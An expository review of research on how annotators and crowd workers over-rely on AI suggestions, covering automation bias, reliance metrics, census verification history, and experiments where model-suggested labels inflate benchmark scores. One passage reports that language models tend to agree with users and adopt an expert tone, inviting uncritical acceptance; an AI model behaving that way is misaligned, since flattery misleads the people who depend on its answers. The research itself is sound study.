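# How far human annotators and other workers rely on AI suggestions, and what reduces it

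## What it means to rely too much on an AI suggestion

People who label data, read medical scans, review papers or write reports now often work with an AI system's answer to hand. Their employer may supply it to save time, or they may get it from a chatbot without telling anyone. Psychologists, survey statisticians and computer scientists study how closely the finished work follows the AI's answer, and they call harmful reliance on it overreliance. Much of the recent research concerns large language models ("models" for short), which learn from text and write answers, labels or drafts on request. The people studied are often annotators, who are paid to label, rate, correct or write data. Many of them are crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through online platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk.

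One such task comes from Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*. An annotator sees a table of greenhouse-gas emissions from a company's report. Above the table stands a figure for one year and one category of emissions, with the words "according to the AI. Is this correct?" She can click "correct" and move on. She can also mark the figure as incorrect, and some annotators then had to type in the right one. The figure may belong to another year or another category, contain a garbled digit, or break one of the rules at the bottom of the screen about what counts. A label that a machine proposes and a person then accepts or corrects is a pre-annotation. (The researchers had in fact written these ones by hand, imitating errors that real models had made.)

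The other case is a writing task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) offered workers on Mechanical Turk one dollar to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words. A worker can read the abstract and write the summary, which takes perhaps four minutes, or paste the abstract and the instructions into ChatGPT and submit the result. The researchers had borrowed the task from an older experiment on the "telephone effect", the way information gets lost or distorted as a message passes from person to person. That experiment needed text written by people, so even a clear, complete and error-free summary from a chatbot could be useless for it.

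### Accuracy and independence

The risk with the annotator is that she may accept a wrong answer. If every figure on her screen were right, she could click "correct" every time and the database would have no errors. Anyone who has the ground truth, meaning the labels treated as correct when someone trains or scores a model, can check her work. Ground truth doesn't help in checking the summarizing worker, because his employer wanted independent work, in which a person forms an answer without seeing a model's. If his summary is good, the employer may not be able to tell that he didn't work independently.

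Whether an employer wants correct answers or the workers' own answers depends on what the data are for. A firm that collects emission figures wants them right and may not care who found them. A researcher who studies how people write, or what they prefer, needs answers that come from people. So does anyone who uses human answers to test a model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West point out that the "human gold standard" is gone once the humans consult a model, and that the researcher could have prompted the model directly, probably for less money. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, add that model answers tend to resemble one another, so data full of them can lose the rare opinions and odd phrasings that researchers want to observe and that may matter for training later models.

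*What is wrong with automation bias* (2026), a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that deference to an AI is itself morally wrong because it interferes with the operator's autonomy and with the duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. On this view, a doctor who approves a correct recommendation without assessing it may still have failed at part of the job.

The two concerns overlap more than the examples suggest, because independent judgments also help make labels accurate. Many projects judge their labels by how often annotators agree. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when all the annotators saw the same pre-annotation, and they cite evidence that the errors left over from pre-annotation are more systematic than the errors people make alone. This matters for any total computed from the labels. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at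 Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) explains that scattered errors in census data partly cancel out in a table, while systematic ones can seriously distort it.

Veselovsky and colleagues caution against equating model use with cheating, since some studies would benefit from it and the line between human and synthetic text is blurry. It is unclear, for example, whether text counts as synthetic after a spellchecker has corrected it. The more neutral term is "unreported model use", which covers cases where a worker uses a model that the employer did not provide for the task, without disclosing it.

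### Reliance, trust and two kinds of error

Reliance is a behavior, while trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects the other party to perform. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them because trust is only one of the things that lead to reliance; people also accept suggestions to save time or reduce their workload. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that people may also have to use a system they distrust. Counting the suggestions people accept therefore measures reliance better than a questionnaire about trust does.

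The standard terms for misplaced reliance date from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (overreliance) from disuse (underuse), which means ignoring or switching off a system that would have helped. For a single suggestion, overreliance means following it when it is wrong and when one's own work or an available check would have given a better answer. Underuse means rejecting a suggestion that was right. In label correction, the matching terms are undercorrection (accepting a wrong suggestion) and overcorrection (rejecting a right one). Appropriate reliance means accepting the right suggestions and rejecting the wrong ones.

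Not every definition of over-reliance requires that a better answer was available. Raees and Papangelis count every accepted error as over-reliance. This is easier to measure, but it means an annotator can count as over-relying even when nobody in her position could have seen the error. It is also hard to say how much checking is reasonable to expect. Looking up every figure in the table takes time, and if the model is nearly always right, accepting some figures unchecked may be sensible even if the annotator misses a few errors.

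Appropriate reliance on AI suggestions requires telling good ones from bad ones, and an annotator's accuracy alone doesn't show whether she has done so. If a model is right 95% of the time, an annotator who accepts every suggestion will also be right 95% of the time, without separating right answers from wrong ones. If a later model is right only 70% of the time, her accuracy will drop to 70%.

Automation bias is one explanation for the failure to discriminate. The term comes from 1990s research on pilots, whose cockpit computers had begun to calculate routes and diagnose faults. Skitka and her co-workers define it as using the machine's output as a shortcut instead of searching for information and weighing it oneself. The aviation researchers identified two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the annotator confirms a figure from the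 wrong year. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, as when software marks one spot on a scan and the radiologist overlooks another. The emissions task can only produce errors of commission, because every item comes with a suggestion. Tools that flag only some items can produce both.

Omission is closely connected to attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, describe a related phenomenon, automation complacency, which occurs when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The operator can then miss a fault the machine didn't flag, without having thought about the machine's advice at all.

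Anchoring differs from automation bias. It is the pull of a first value on a later judgement, and psychologists described it in the 1970s with no automation involved. Suppose a teacher sees that a model gave an essay 8 out of 10 before she grades it. She shows automation bias if she enters 8 without reading the essay, and anchoring if she reads it carefully but enters 7 where she would otherwise have given 5. Telling her to read the essay would help only with automation bias, since the anchored teacher has already read it. Hiding the model's grade until she has entered her own should help with both.

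### From census offices to language models

Census offices had met the same problem decades earlier, when clerks checked other clerks' work. Clerks turn written answers on census forms, such as "brain surgeon", into occupation codes. They make many mistakes, so a second clerk checks the codes. Lyberg, a statistician at Statistics Sweden, described two ways to do this. In dependent verification, the second clerk sees the first clerk's code and decides whether it is correct. In independent verification, the second clerk codes the answer without seeing the first code, and someone then compares the two. The 1960 US census used three independent coders and let the majority decide. The US and Swedish censuses of 1970 saved money by calling in a third coder only when the first two disagreed.

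Dependent verification is quick and cheap, but it misses many errors. Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that half of the wrong codes survive the check. Lyberg pointed out that if this holds whoever does the checking, fewer errors remain when the better clerks code and the weaker ones check. Suppose one group of clerks errs 20 percent of the time and another 10 percent. Usually the weaker group codes and the stronger group checks, which leaves 20% × 0.5 = 10% of the codes wrong. Swapping the roles leaves 10% × 0.5 = 5%. Managers still resisted the swap. If people checked AI suggestions with a similarly fixed catch rate, money would be better spent on a more accurate model than on more skilled reviewers. The practical question behind most research on overreliance is whether training and task design can raise the catch rate.

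By 1986 Statistics Sweden had more or less replaced dependent with independent verification, which cost more money and took more time. Independent verification also has weaknesses. Lyberg relays an example from cause-of-death coding, where the instructions assign code 111 to a certain diagnosis, but 123 if a second diagnosis also appears on the form. If the form lists both, two coders who stop reading after the first instruction will agree on 111 and outvote a third who correctly wrote 123.

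Automation then entered this work in two forms. In its 1978 household survey, Statistics Sweden used a computer to code the purchases whose descriptions matched the program's dictionary. Clerks coded the rest without a suggestion, so they had nothing to defer to. In pre-annotation, the machine proposes a label and a person reviews it, which is dependent verification with a machine in place of the first clerk.

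Language models have extended this arrangement to almost any task that involves text. They have also made errors harder to spot because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, an answer may be only partly right, with the wrong parts written as fluently and confidently as the rest. Crowd workers can now also get AI suggestions privately, from a chatbot in another browser tab.

### Why people accept wrong suggestions

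Independent checking is expensive, so survey researchers wanted to know why dependent checking fails and whether they could fix it. In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) looked for the mental mechanisms behind these failures. Beck and colleagues later applied four principles from that paper to AI suggestions and designed their emissions experiment to test some of them. The principles point to different remedies.

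People try to save mental effort. Accepting the emissions figure takes one click, while rejecting it may mean searching the table and typing a number. Survey respondents behave similarly when they learn that a certain answer triggers follow-up questions and stop giving it. Beck and colleagues therefore predicted that annotators would correct less when each correction took more work, and that a bonus for accuracy would lead them to correct more. If effort is the main cause, the remedy is to make rejecting easier or accepting harder, and a warning that changes neither should do little. This principle also explains the summarizing worker's behavior better than the others do. He earns a dollar either way, so he may be able to judge the chatbot's summary but prefer the quicker route. Blocking copy and paste would reduce the time he saves.

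People also rely on rules of thumb, such as trusting a first impression. If the first few suggestions are right, an annotator may conclude that the system is good and stop looking closely. Beck and colleagues therefore expected annotators who saw three wrong suggestions at the start to behave differently later from those who saw three right ones. A practice round with planted errors should then make people more watchful, though they may overcorrect somewhat. Cognitive forcing should also make them more watchful. It adds a step to the interface that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion, for instance by having them give their own answer first.

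Liking or trusting a source can override reasoning about what it says. If this drives acceptance, people with a favourable view of AI should let more errors through than sceptics on the same task with the same instructions, and employers should consider who reviews the suggestions as well as how the task works. How the suggestion is presented should matter too. Ibrahim and colleagues list features of language models that invite this kind of acceptance, including human-like conversation, an expert tone and a tendency to agree with the user, all of which a bare label in a form lacks.

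The last of the four principles is that people expect a system to be logical. An annotator who sees a surprising figure may suppose that the AI applied some rule she has forgotten, and drop a correct objection. The natural remedy would be to show reviewers where a model fails and how irregular the failures are. This seems especially relevant to language models, which can handle a hard item and then fail on an easy one. The principle is also the hardest of the four to test. Beck and colleagues derived no hypothesis from it, because an accepted error looks the same whatever the annotator assumed, and their experiment could not observe the assumption.

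Shared responsibility, which is not on that list, may also lead reviewers to miss errors. A reviewer who regards the machine as a colleague, or who knows that somebody else will check the work afterwards, has less reason to look hard herself. If reviewers miss errors only because each of them gets tired or takes shortcuts, a second reviewer should catch some of what the first one missed. But if each leaves the checking to the other, a second reviewer adds cost and catches few extra errors, and it is better to make one person answerable for the result. Skitka and her co-workers, who wrote of a human tendency to travel "the road of least cognitive effort", examined this by comparing two-person crews with people who monitored an automated system alone.

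## Measuring reliance when the suggestion is on the screen

An employer who supplies the suggestions can log what each annotator saw and what she submitted. Researchers can still get very different figures for reliance from the same log, depending on what they count and what they divide it by. Suppose an annotator reviews 100 suggested labels, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. She accepts 76 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, and corrects the other 8 wrong ones.

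### Acceptance and the two error rates

Her acceptance rate is the number of suggestions she accepts divided by the number she sees, or (76 + 12) / 100 = 88%. Computing it doesn't require the ground truth, so any labeling tool that logs clicks can report it. But the rate is the same whichever 88 suggestions she accepts. She would have 92 correct labels if she accepted all 80 right suggestions and 8 wrong ones, but only 68 if she accepted all 20 wrong suggestions and 68 right ones.

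Questionnaires are a weak substitute even for this crude count. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between the reliance people described and how often they followed the advice, so their descriptions explain about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

With ground truth, researchers can compute the three rates that Beck and colleagues use:

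- undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions = 12 / 20 = 60%
- overcorrection = right suggestions rejected / all right suggestions = 4 / 80 = 5%
- accuracy = (right suggestions accepted + wrong suggestions rejected) / all suggestions = (76 + 8) / 100 = 84%

Accuracy is the most common of these measures. Raees and Papangelis found it in 16 of the 22 papers they reviewed. It has to be compared with the model's own accuracy. If a model gets 80 of 100 items right, an annotator who catches 8 of the 20 wrong suggestions but rejects 4 of the right ones scores 84%, four points more than if she had accepted everything. If the model improves to 95 right answers and she catches wrong suggestions and rejects right ones at the same rates, she scores about 92%, nearly three points less than if she had accepted everything, because she now catches only 2 wrong suggestions and still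 rejects four or five right ones.

In an experiment, an overall score can improve even if people don't get better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations alongside AI advice, and the share of cases that people handled appropriately rose by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. It found no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance.

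An annotator can bring her undercorrection rate down to zero by rejecting every suggestion, so that rate isn't enough on its own either. The difference between her acceptance rates for good and bad suggestions, here 95% − 60% = 35 points, is a quick check on whether she can tell them apart. It is zero for someone who accepts everything and about zero for someone who accepts at random. Undercorrection also depends on which errors are in the batch. Beck and colleagues' annotators caught 82% of the garbled digits but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules.

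### What the annotator would have answered alone

An undercorrection rate of 60% counts all 12 accepted errors as caused by the suggestions, but people make some of these errors without help. Suppose a control group labels the same items without suggestions, and they give the model's wrong label on 5 of the 20 on average. Then the suggestions account for only 12 − 5 = 7 of the acceptances. That 5 can't be estimated from data on assisted annotators alone. It tends to be large when items are hard for both people and models, and when there are few labels to choose from. With only two labels, every unaided mistake on those 20 items matches the model's, whereas few mistakes match if people type in a number.

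The control group also shows how much the suggestions help. Suppose its members get 60 of the 80 items the model gets right and 15 of the 20 it gets wrong, for an accuracy of 75%. The assisted annotator gets 16 more of the 80 right and 7 fewer of the 20, so her accuracy is 84%. That is higher than both the control group's accuracy and the model's 80%, which would be hard to guess from her undercorrection rate of 60%.

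Researchers can also get the comparison from a single person by having her answer first, then showing her the suggestion and letting her revise. Twenty of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review used this design. If the annotator's own first answers match the control group's, her 100 items might look like this:

| Her first answer | Suggestion | Items | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
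| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| right | wrong | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| same wrong label | wrong | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which she changes her answer to match the model's: (16 + 7) / (20 + 15) = 23 / 35, or 66%. Unlike the acceptance rate, it leaves out items on which she would have given the model's answer anyway. But it doesn't distinguish the 16 good changes from the 7 bad ones.

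Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that separate them. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases she ends up getting right when her first answer was wrong and the advice was right, here 16 / 20 = 80%. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she stays right when her first answer was right and the advice was wrong, here 8 / 15 = 53%. As *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates the definitions, she gets no credit for rejecting wrong advice if she then switches from her right answer to a third label.

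Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features mattered (by 0.3 to 32.9%, with 99% confidence). They also had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation (by 1.0 to 24.6%, with 95% confidence). These intervals are very wide, but the pattern is what one would expect if examples just made people more willing to follow the AI. A researcher who reported only relative AI reliance would have called the result an improvement.

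The two measures have limitations too. They ignore items on which the annotator and the model start out agreeing, so they leave out the five shared errors, although seeing the model repeat her mistake may have kept her from rechecking her answer. Their denominators also shrink as people get better. An annotator who starts out wrong on only three of the items with right suggestions can score only 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Finally, asking for a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing, so the figures may understate reliance in ordinary work, where people see the suggestion at once.

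Papers that report "over-reliance" may mean quite different fractions. This annotator's over-reliance is 60% if the term means undercorrection, and 7 / 15 = 47% if it means giving up right answers for wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides the same seven cases by all initial disagreements, which gives 7 / 35 = 20%. It helps to check the denominators before comparing two papers.

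### Agreement between annotators

Beck and colleagues warn that a shared suggestion can inflate agreement between annotators. In the worked example, two annotators who accept every suggestion agree on all 100 labels, even though 20 of those labels are wrong.

A less extreme case is more worrying, because nobody would spot it. Suppose two annotators with the acceptance rates above independently choose between two possible labels. They agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 when the suggestion is right, and 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 when it is wrong. Over 100 items they agree about 83 times. A manager who assumed that their mistakes were unrelated would conclude that each is right about 90% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Each is actually right 84% of the time, and on about seven items both have accepted the model's error. To learn much from agreement, the project has to withhold the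 suggestion from at least one annotator, as Lyberg's independent verification withheld the first clerk's code.

### Suggestions on a scale

If the answer is a number, such as a grade or a price, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 40, sees a suggestion of 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of advice of (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The weight is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice, and it can be extreme when the two are close. For example, a person who starts at 59, sees 60 and ends at 62 gets a weight of 3. Averages can also be ambiguous, since a mean of 0.5 may come from a group in which everybody went halfway or from one in which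 half adopted the advice and half ignored it.

The weight a person puts on advice is the share of the distance she moves from her first answer toward the suggestion. If she moves from 40 to 55 after seeing a suggestion of 60, her weight is 0.75 whatever the right answer is. The move helps if the right answer is 58 and hurts if it is 42. Over many items, if neither the person nor the model errs systematically in one direction and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is the variance of her errors divided by the sum of both variances. If her typical error is twice the model's, her variance is four times as large, so the best weight is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 and 0.75 is slightly too low. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 and 0.75 is too high.

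### Written drafts

Writers rarely accept or reject a model's draft outright, so researchers compare the finished text with the draft. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, usually divided by length. If a writer changes "direct emissions fell in 2020" to "direct emissions rose in 2020", the distance is 4 characters out of 29. That change reverses the meaning of the sentence, and she may have spent ten minutes checking the company's accounts before making it. If the same check had shown that "fell" was correct, the distance would be zero.

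Large edits can also take little thought. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 beginners worked on audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. They deleted an average of 11.3 clips per session when the AI draft was poor, compared with 1.1 when it was better. Most deletions from the poor drafts (549 of 664) removed clips that repeated what a neighboring clip covered, and one video with continuous narration in its soundtrack accounted for 423 of them. Removing such repetition is not evidence that the editors were thinking independently of the draft. Some subtle inaccuracies also remained after editing.

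Edit distance doesn't account for timing or voice, so Do and colleagues built an index of how much of the AI draft survives. Text and timing each carry 45% of the weight, and the remaining 10% is split between voice and whether the video pauses for the narration. The text score is 50% edit distance, 40% meaning and 10% style. An editor who records her own voice over an otherwise unchanged script gets 5% of the credit. The researchers chose the weights themselves and write that more data could refine them. The index is a reasonable way to share out credit, but it doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked the draft. To measure that, a researcher could test for undercorrection by planting known errors in the draft and counting how many survive.

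Word overlap, or Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, used a version that counts only strings of letters. By that count, the "fell" and "rose" sentences share three words out of five, for a score of 0.6, and changing an emissions figure from 533 to 869 would not change the score. To measure similarity of meaning, researchers use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which ranges from −1 to 1. This method detects paraphrases that word overlap misses, but two texts about the same subject score high even if neither writer has seen the other's work.

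Welzel and Vincent dealt with this by scoring unaided writers too. Their 47 participants each wrote two pieces about an O. Henry story, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. The researchers compared the unaided pieces with the suggestion that other participants had seen for the same task. Unaided pieces scored 0.642 for similarity of meaning and assisted ones 0.676. Without the baseline, 0.676 might pass for heavy borrowing, when the difference is 0.034 and could be chance. Word overlap rose from 0.093 to 0.108, just at the usual threshold of significance, and agreement in positive or negative tone from 0.040 to 0.092. Most of the effect came from the task in which people saw a complete answer and not just bullet points. (The baseline also depends on the unaided writers being unaided. Welzel and Vincent excluded 7 of their 54 recruits for using outside tools.)

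Of the 37 participants who reported using the suggestion, 22 wrote that it had given them direction, and only 10 mentioned wording. Word overlap may be low when a writer borrows an argument but puts it in her own words. Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption" and reserve "overreliance" for cases where somebody has shown harm, but adoption is itself a harm when an employer has asked for independent work.

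### A bias, or sensible use of a good adviser?

To call reliance a bias, we need a standard for how much a sensible person would rely on the suggestion. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) provides one by modeling how people combine advice with what they see for themselves. In the paper's experiments, people see an AI's prediction and facts about a student, such as absences and past failures, and predict whether the student will pass or fail a class. In the model, a rational person multiplies her starting odds by the odds that the student's record suggests and by the odds that the AI's prediction suggests. An anchored person does the same, but first raises the AI's odds to a power β greater than 1.

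Suppose passing and failing are equally common, and an AI that is right 85% of the time predicts a pass. Its prediction gives odds of 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1, in favor of a pass. If the student's record favors failure by 3 to 1, the combined odds are 5.7 / 3 = 1.9 to 1 in favor of a pass, and a rational person follows the AI against her own reading. If the record favors failure by 10 to 1, she should overrule the AI. An anchored person with β = 2 squares the AI's odds and gets 32 to 1, so she still follows the AI when the record favors failure by 10 to 1.

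Rastogi and colleagues measured β indirectly, by how often people agreed with the AI, arguing that agreement rises with β. It does, but it also rises with how accurate people believe the AI to be, and the researchers had misled them about that. The 47 participants in the first experiment, all from Mechanical Turk, learned that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true of the 15 practice cases. In the 36 test cases it was right only 58.3% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct predictions. At that accuracy, the odds that a prediction is right are only 1.4 to 1. Anyone who knew this would overrule the AI if a student's record favored the opposite prediction by 3 to 1. But a participant who believed the 85% figure would be right to follow the AI, given what she knew.

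Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, makes this his main objection. He thinks the AI's prediction is better understood as information whose weight depends on the accuracy the experimenters claimed for it. The mistakes people make when they act sensibly on false information aren't evidence of a bias.

Rastogi and colleagues gave people 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, in random order, and nobody could move on early. Their main finding is that disagreement with the eight reversed predictions rose from 48% at 10 seconds to 67% at 25. They infer that people start from the AI's answer and need time to move away from it. Collins replies that people may simply defer to the AI unless they see a clear reason not to, and that counts of disagreement can't distinguish between the two processes. The false 85% can't explain the difference by itself, since it was the same at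 every time limit. But a person who has had only 10 seconds with a student's record has weaker evidence of her own, so even with β = 1 she should defer more often. The result is also statistically fragile, with an estimated effect of 0.01 per second and a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.018. Collins adds that the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance or published the data.

In the second experiment, the AI lacked three facts that participants could see, including the hours a student spent studying. People who worked without the AI did better than the assisted groups on cases where the AI was wrong, and Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence of harm from anchoring. Collins points out that the assisted groups did markedly better where the AI was right, and that they could have avoided doing worse where it was wrong only by ignoring it. In his reading, whatever made people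 follow wrong advice less also made them follow right advice less. Rastogi and colleagues report that overall performance was roughly equal however they allocated time. They claim a narrower benefit: people who got more time on cases where the AI had low confidence, and knew why, were better at resisting its suggestions when those were wrong.

Collins has the stronger argument about the word "bias", at least for these experiments. He also suggests that people usually give a good model too little weight, and cites Vaccaro and co-workers' meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. That result doesn't establish his point, because a team can do worse than the AI by rejecting good advice or by accepting the wrong pieces of advice.

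Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show how the usual definitions of reliance lead to contradictions in this setting. Suppose another annotator accepts 70 of the 80 right suggestions and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. She gets 76 labels right but would have got 80 by accepting every suggestion, so she seems to rely on them too little. But she accepts 14 wrong suggestions and rejects only 10 right ones, so she also seems to rely on them too much.

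Guo and colleagues address this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and, in each disagreement, picks either the person's own first answer or the AI's. The annotator in the table disagreed with the model 35 times and switched 23 times. If the items contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the ideal decision-maker switches 20 times and gets 95 labels right, missing only the five that both the annotator and the model got wrong. By this standard the annotator over-relies, switching in 66% of disagreements against the ideal 57%. But she could have switched 23 times and still got 92 labels right if she had chosen the best items to switch on. Of the 11 labels that separate her 84 from the ideal 95, 3 are lost by switching too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 8 by switching on the wrong items, which they call discrimination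 loss. A warning to trust the AI less could recover at most the 3 labels lost by switching too often.

Whether her 66% is too high or too low depends on what the screen shows. If nothing on it helped her tell good suggestions from bad, she would do best to follow the model in every disagreement, because it is right in 20 of the 35, and 66% would be too low.

To tell bias from sensible use, experimenters would therefore have to collect each person's own answer and confidence before the suggestion appears, and compare both with the ground truth. They would also have to tell people the model's true accuracy and vary that accuracy between groups. Sensible users follow a model that is 90% accurate more often than one that is 60% accurate, and overrule either when their own evidence is strong enough. People who keep following the model when their own evidence outweighs its stated accuracy are giving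 it too much weight.

A purer test would use suggestions that people know to be random. Collins describes a classic experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People estimated 25% after seeing 10 and 45% after seeing 65. If annotators still move towards a label or number they know a machine drew at random, no belief about the machine's accuracy can justify the shift.

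The experimenter would also need to know how much time and pay an annotator loses by checking. Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker takes in everything on the screen without losing either, while an annotator on piece rates loses money with every minute she spends on a table. Rastogi and colleagues cite work that treats insufficient adjustment as a rational trade between time and accuracy, so they are closer to Collins on this point than the dispute suggests. Some of the eight labels lost to poor discrimination may be ones she didn't check because the pay was too low.

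## Experiments with annotators who are shown model labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how much a model's suggestions change annotators' answers on a task where people can reasonably disagree. They used 28 small-group conversations that New York's health department and its partners hosted in 2022. People talked about what helped them through the pandemic and how they decided about the COVID-19 vaccine. Community workers then wrote a codebook, a list of themes with definitions, for marking what each speaker mentioned.

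The codebook has 20 labels, and annotators tick every one that applies to a quote of about 600 characters. In one quote, a speaker praises a local organization because "you come, you get jobs". Annotators saw the suggested label "Employers", which they could accept or reject. The codebook reserves that label for workplaces that influence a health decision. GPT-4 applied it to 24 of the 200 quotes in the experiment, while 8 quotes received it from a majority of unaided annotators.

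Five crowd workers from Prolific labeled each quote in each version of the task, and nobody took part in more than one version. A control group saw no suggestions, and three other groups saw the labels GPT-4 had picked:

- as a list under the quote, headed "Suggested tags"
- as the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- as highlighted options among the checkboxes

Schroeder and colleagues also repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an openly available model, and with conversations from Boston. In all, 410 people took part.

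### How far the labels moved

The main measure is the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose. This share depends on how many of the five annotators had to agree before a label counted.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Highlighting had the strongest effect on unanimity, and all five annotators confirmed 38% of the labels. Llama's suggestions had a somewhat weaker effect, with three of five annotators confirming 65%.

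These figures describe crowds, and a majority vote exaggerates the change in each person because a shared suggestion pushes everyone the same way. Suppose an annotator would tick a certain label 45% of the time unaided and 70% of the time when the screen suggests it. If five such people decide independently, a majority ticks the label 41% of the time unaided and 84% of the time with the suggestion.

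Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them. The average rating across all versions was 1.24 on a scale from 0 (not helpful or accurate) to 2. This is weak evidence about disclosure in general, because people who saw only "Suggested tags" may well have guessed that a machine had produced the tags.

In the New York experiments, the assisted workers reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community's concerns. Schroeder and colleagues had also mixed in questions on which nearly everyone in a pilot had agreed. Workers failed 11.6% of these, with no significant difference between the groups. So the suggestions didn't stop people from reading altogether, but we can't learn much about how people handle doubtful questions from ones with obvious answers.

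It is hard to say whether the assisted labels were worse. People overlook things when they face 20 checkboxes, and a suggestion can draw attention to a label that does apply, so some of the extra agreement with GPT-4 could be improvement. The community workers who wrote the codebook had also labeled quotes from the conversations. Comparing both crowds with their labels would have helped settle this, but Schroeder and colleagues report no such comparison. They treat the unaided majority as the ground truth, which is debatable because the unaided annotators agreed so little with one another.

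### Why the model's score goes up

Projects often use human labels as the answer key for testing a model. A common score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are in the key) with recall (the share of the key's labels that the model found). For a single label, it works out to:

F1 = 2 × labels in both / (labels from the model + labels in the key)

GPT-4 had an average F1 of .47 (on a scale from 0 to 1) across the 20 labels when scored against the majority votes of unaided annotators. The same GPT-4 output averaged .79 when scored against the votes of annotators who had seen its suggestions as a plain list.

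An example with invented counts shows where the extra points come from. Suppose the model gives a label to 20 of the 200 quotes.

1. The unaided crowd gives the label to 14 quotes, and 8 of them are among the model's 20. The model's score is 2 × 8 / (20 + 14) = 16 / 34 = .47.
2. A second crowd sees the suggestions. It finds the same 6 quotes that the model missed, but it confirms 17 of the model's 20 labels where the unaided crowd agreed with 8. The key now contains 17 + 6 = 23 quotes.
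3. The model's score is now 2 × 17 / (20 + 23) = 34 / 43 = .79.

The nine additional confirmations produce the whole increase. The model still misses the same six quotes, but nine labels that counted as false alarms now count as hits. The example uses confirmation rates close to those in the experiment (40% unaided and 85% assisted), so a rise of this size could come entirely from people accepting more suggestions.

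Seeing GPT-4's suggestions changed the annotators' answer key much more for some labels than for others. GPT-4's score for "Health Education & Support" was .20 against the unaided annotators' key and .76 against the key from annotators who saw its suggestions, while its score for discussions of a post-pandemic future was .81 against both. The score of .20 suggests that GPT-4 and the unaided annotators understood the label differently. Someone who saw only the .76 would conclude that GPT-4 applies the concept much as people do, when the annotators had adopted GPT-4's version of it.

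A team can end up testing a model against its own answers if it has people approve the model's labels, calls the result human-reviewed, and later uses it as a benchmark, though Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would do this deliberately. Testing a different model may not solve the problem. Llama scored .44 against unaided annotators but .62 against GPT-4's labels, so the two models resembled each other more than either resembled the annotators. Labels made with GPT-4's help would probably inflate Llama's score too. The straightforward precaution is to set aside some items for annotators who never see a model's answer, and test models on those items.

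Labels from experts who see a model's suggestions can inflate the model's score in the same way. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy specialists to assign topics to interview transcripts, with and without GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's precision was 44% and its recall 58% when measured against the topics they assigned unaided, compared with 71% and 80% when measured against those they assigned with its suggestions.

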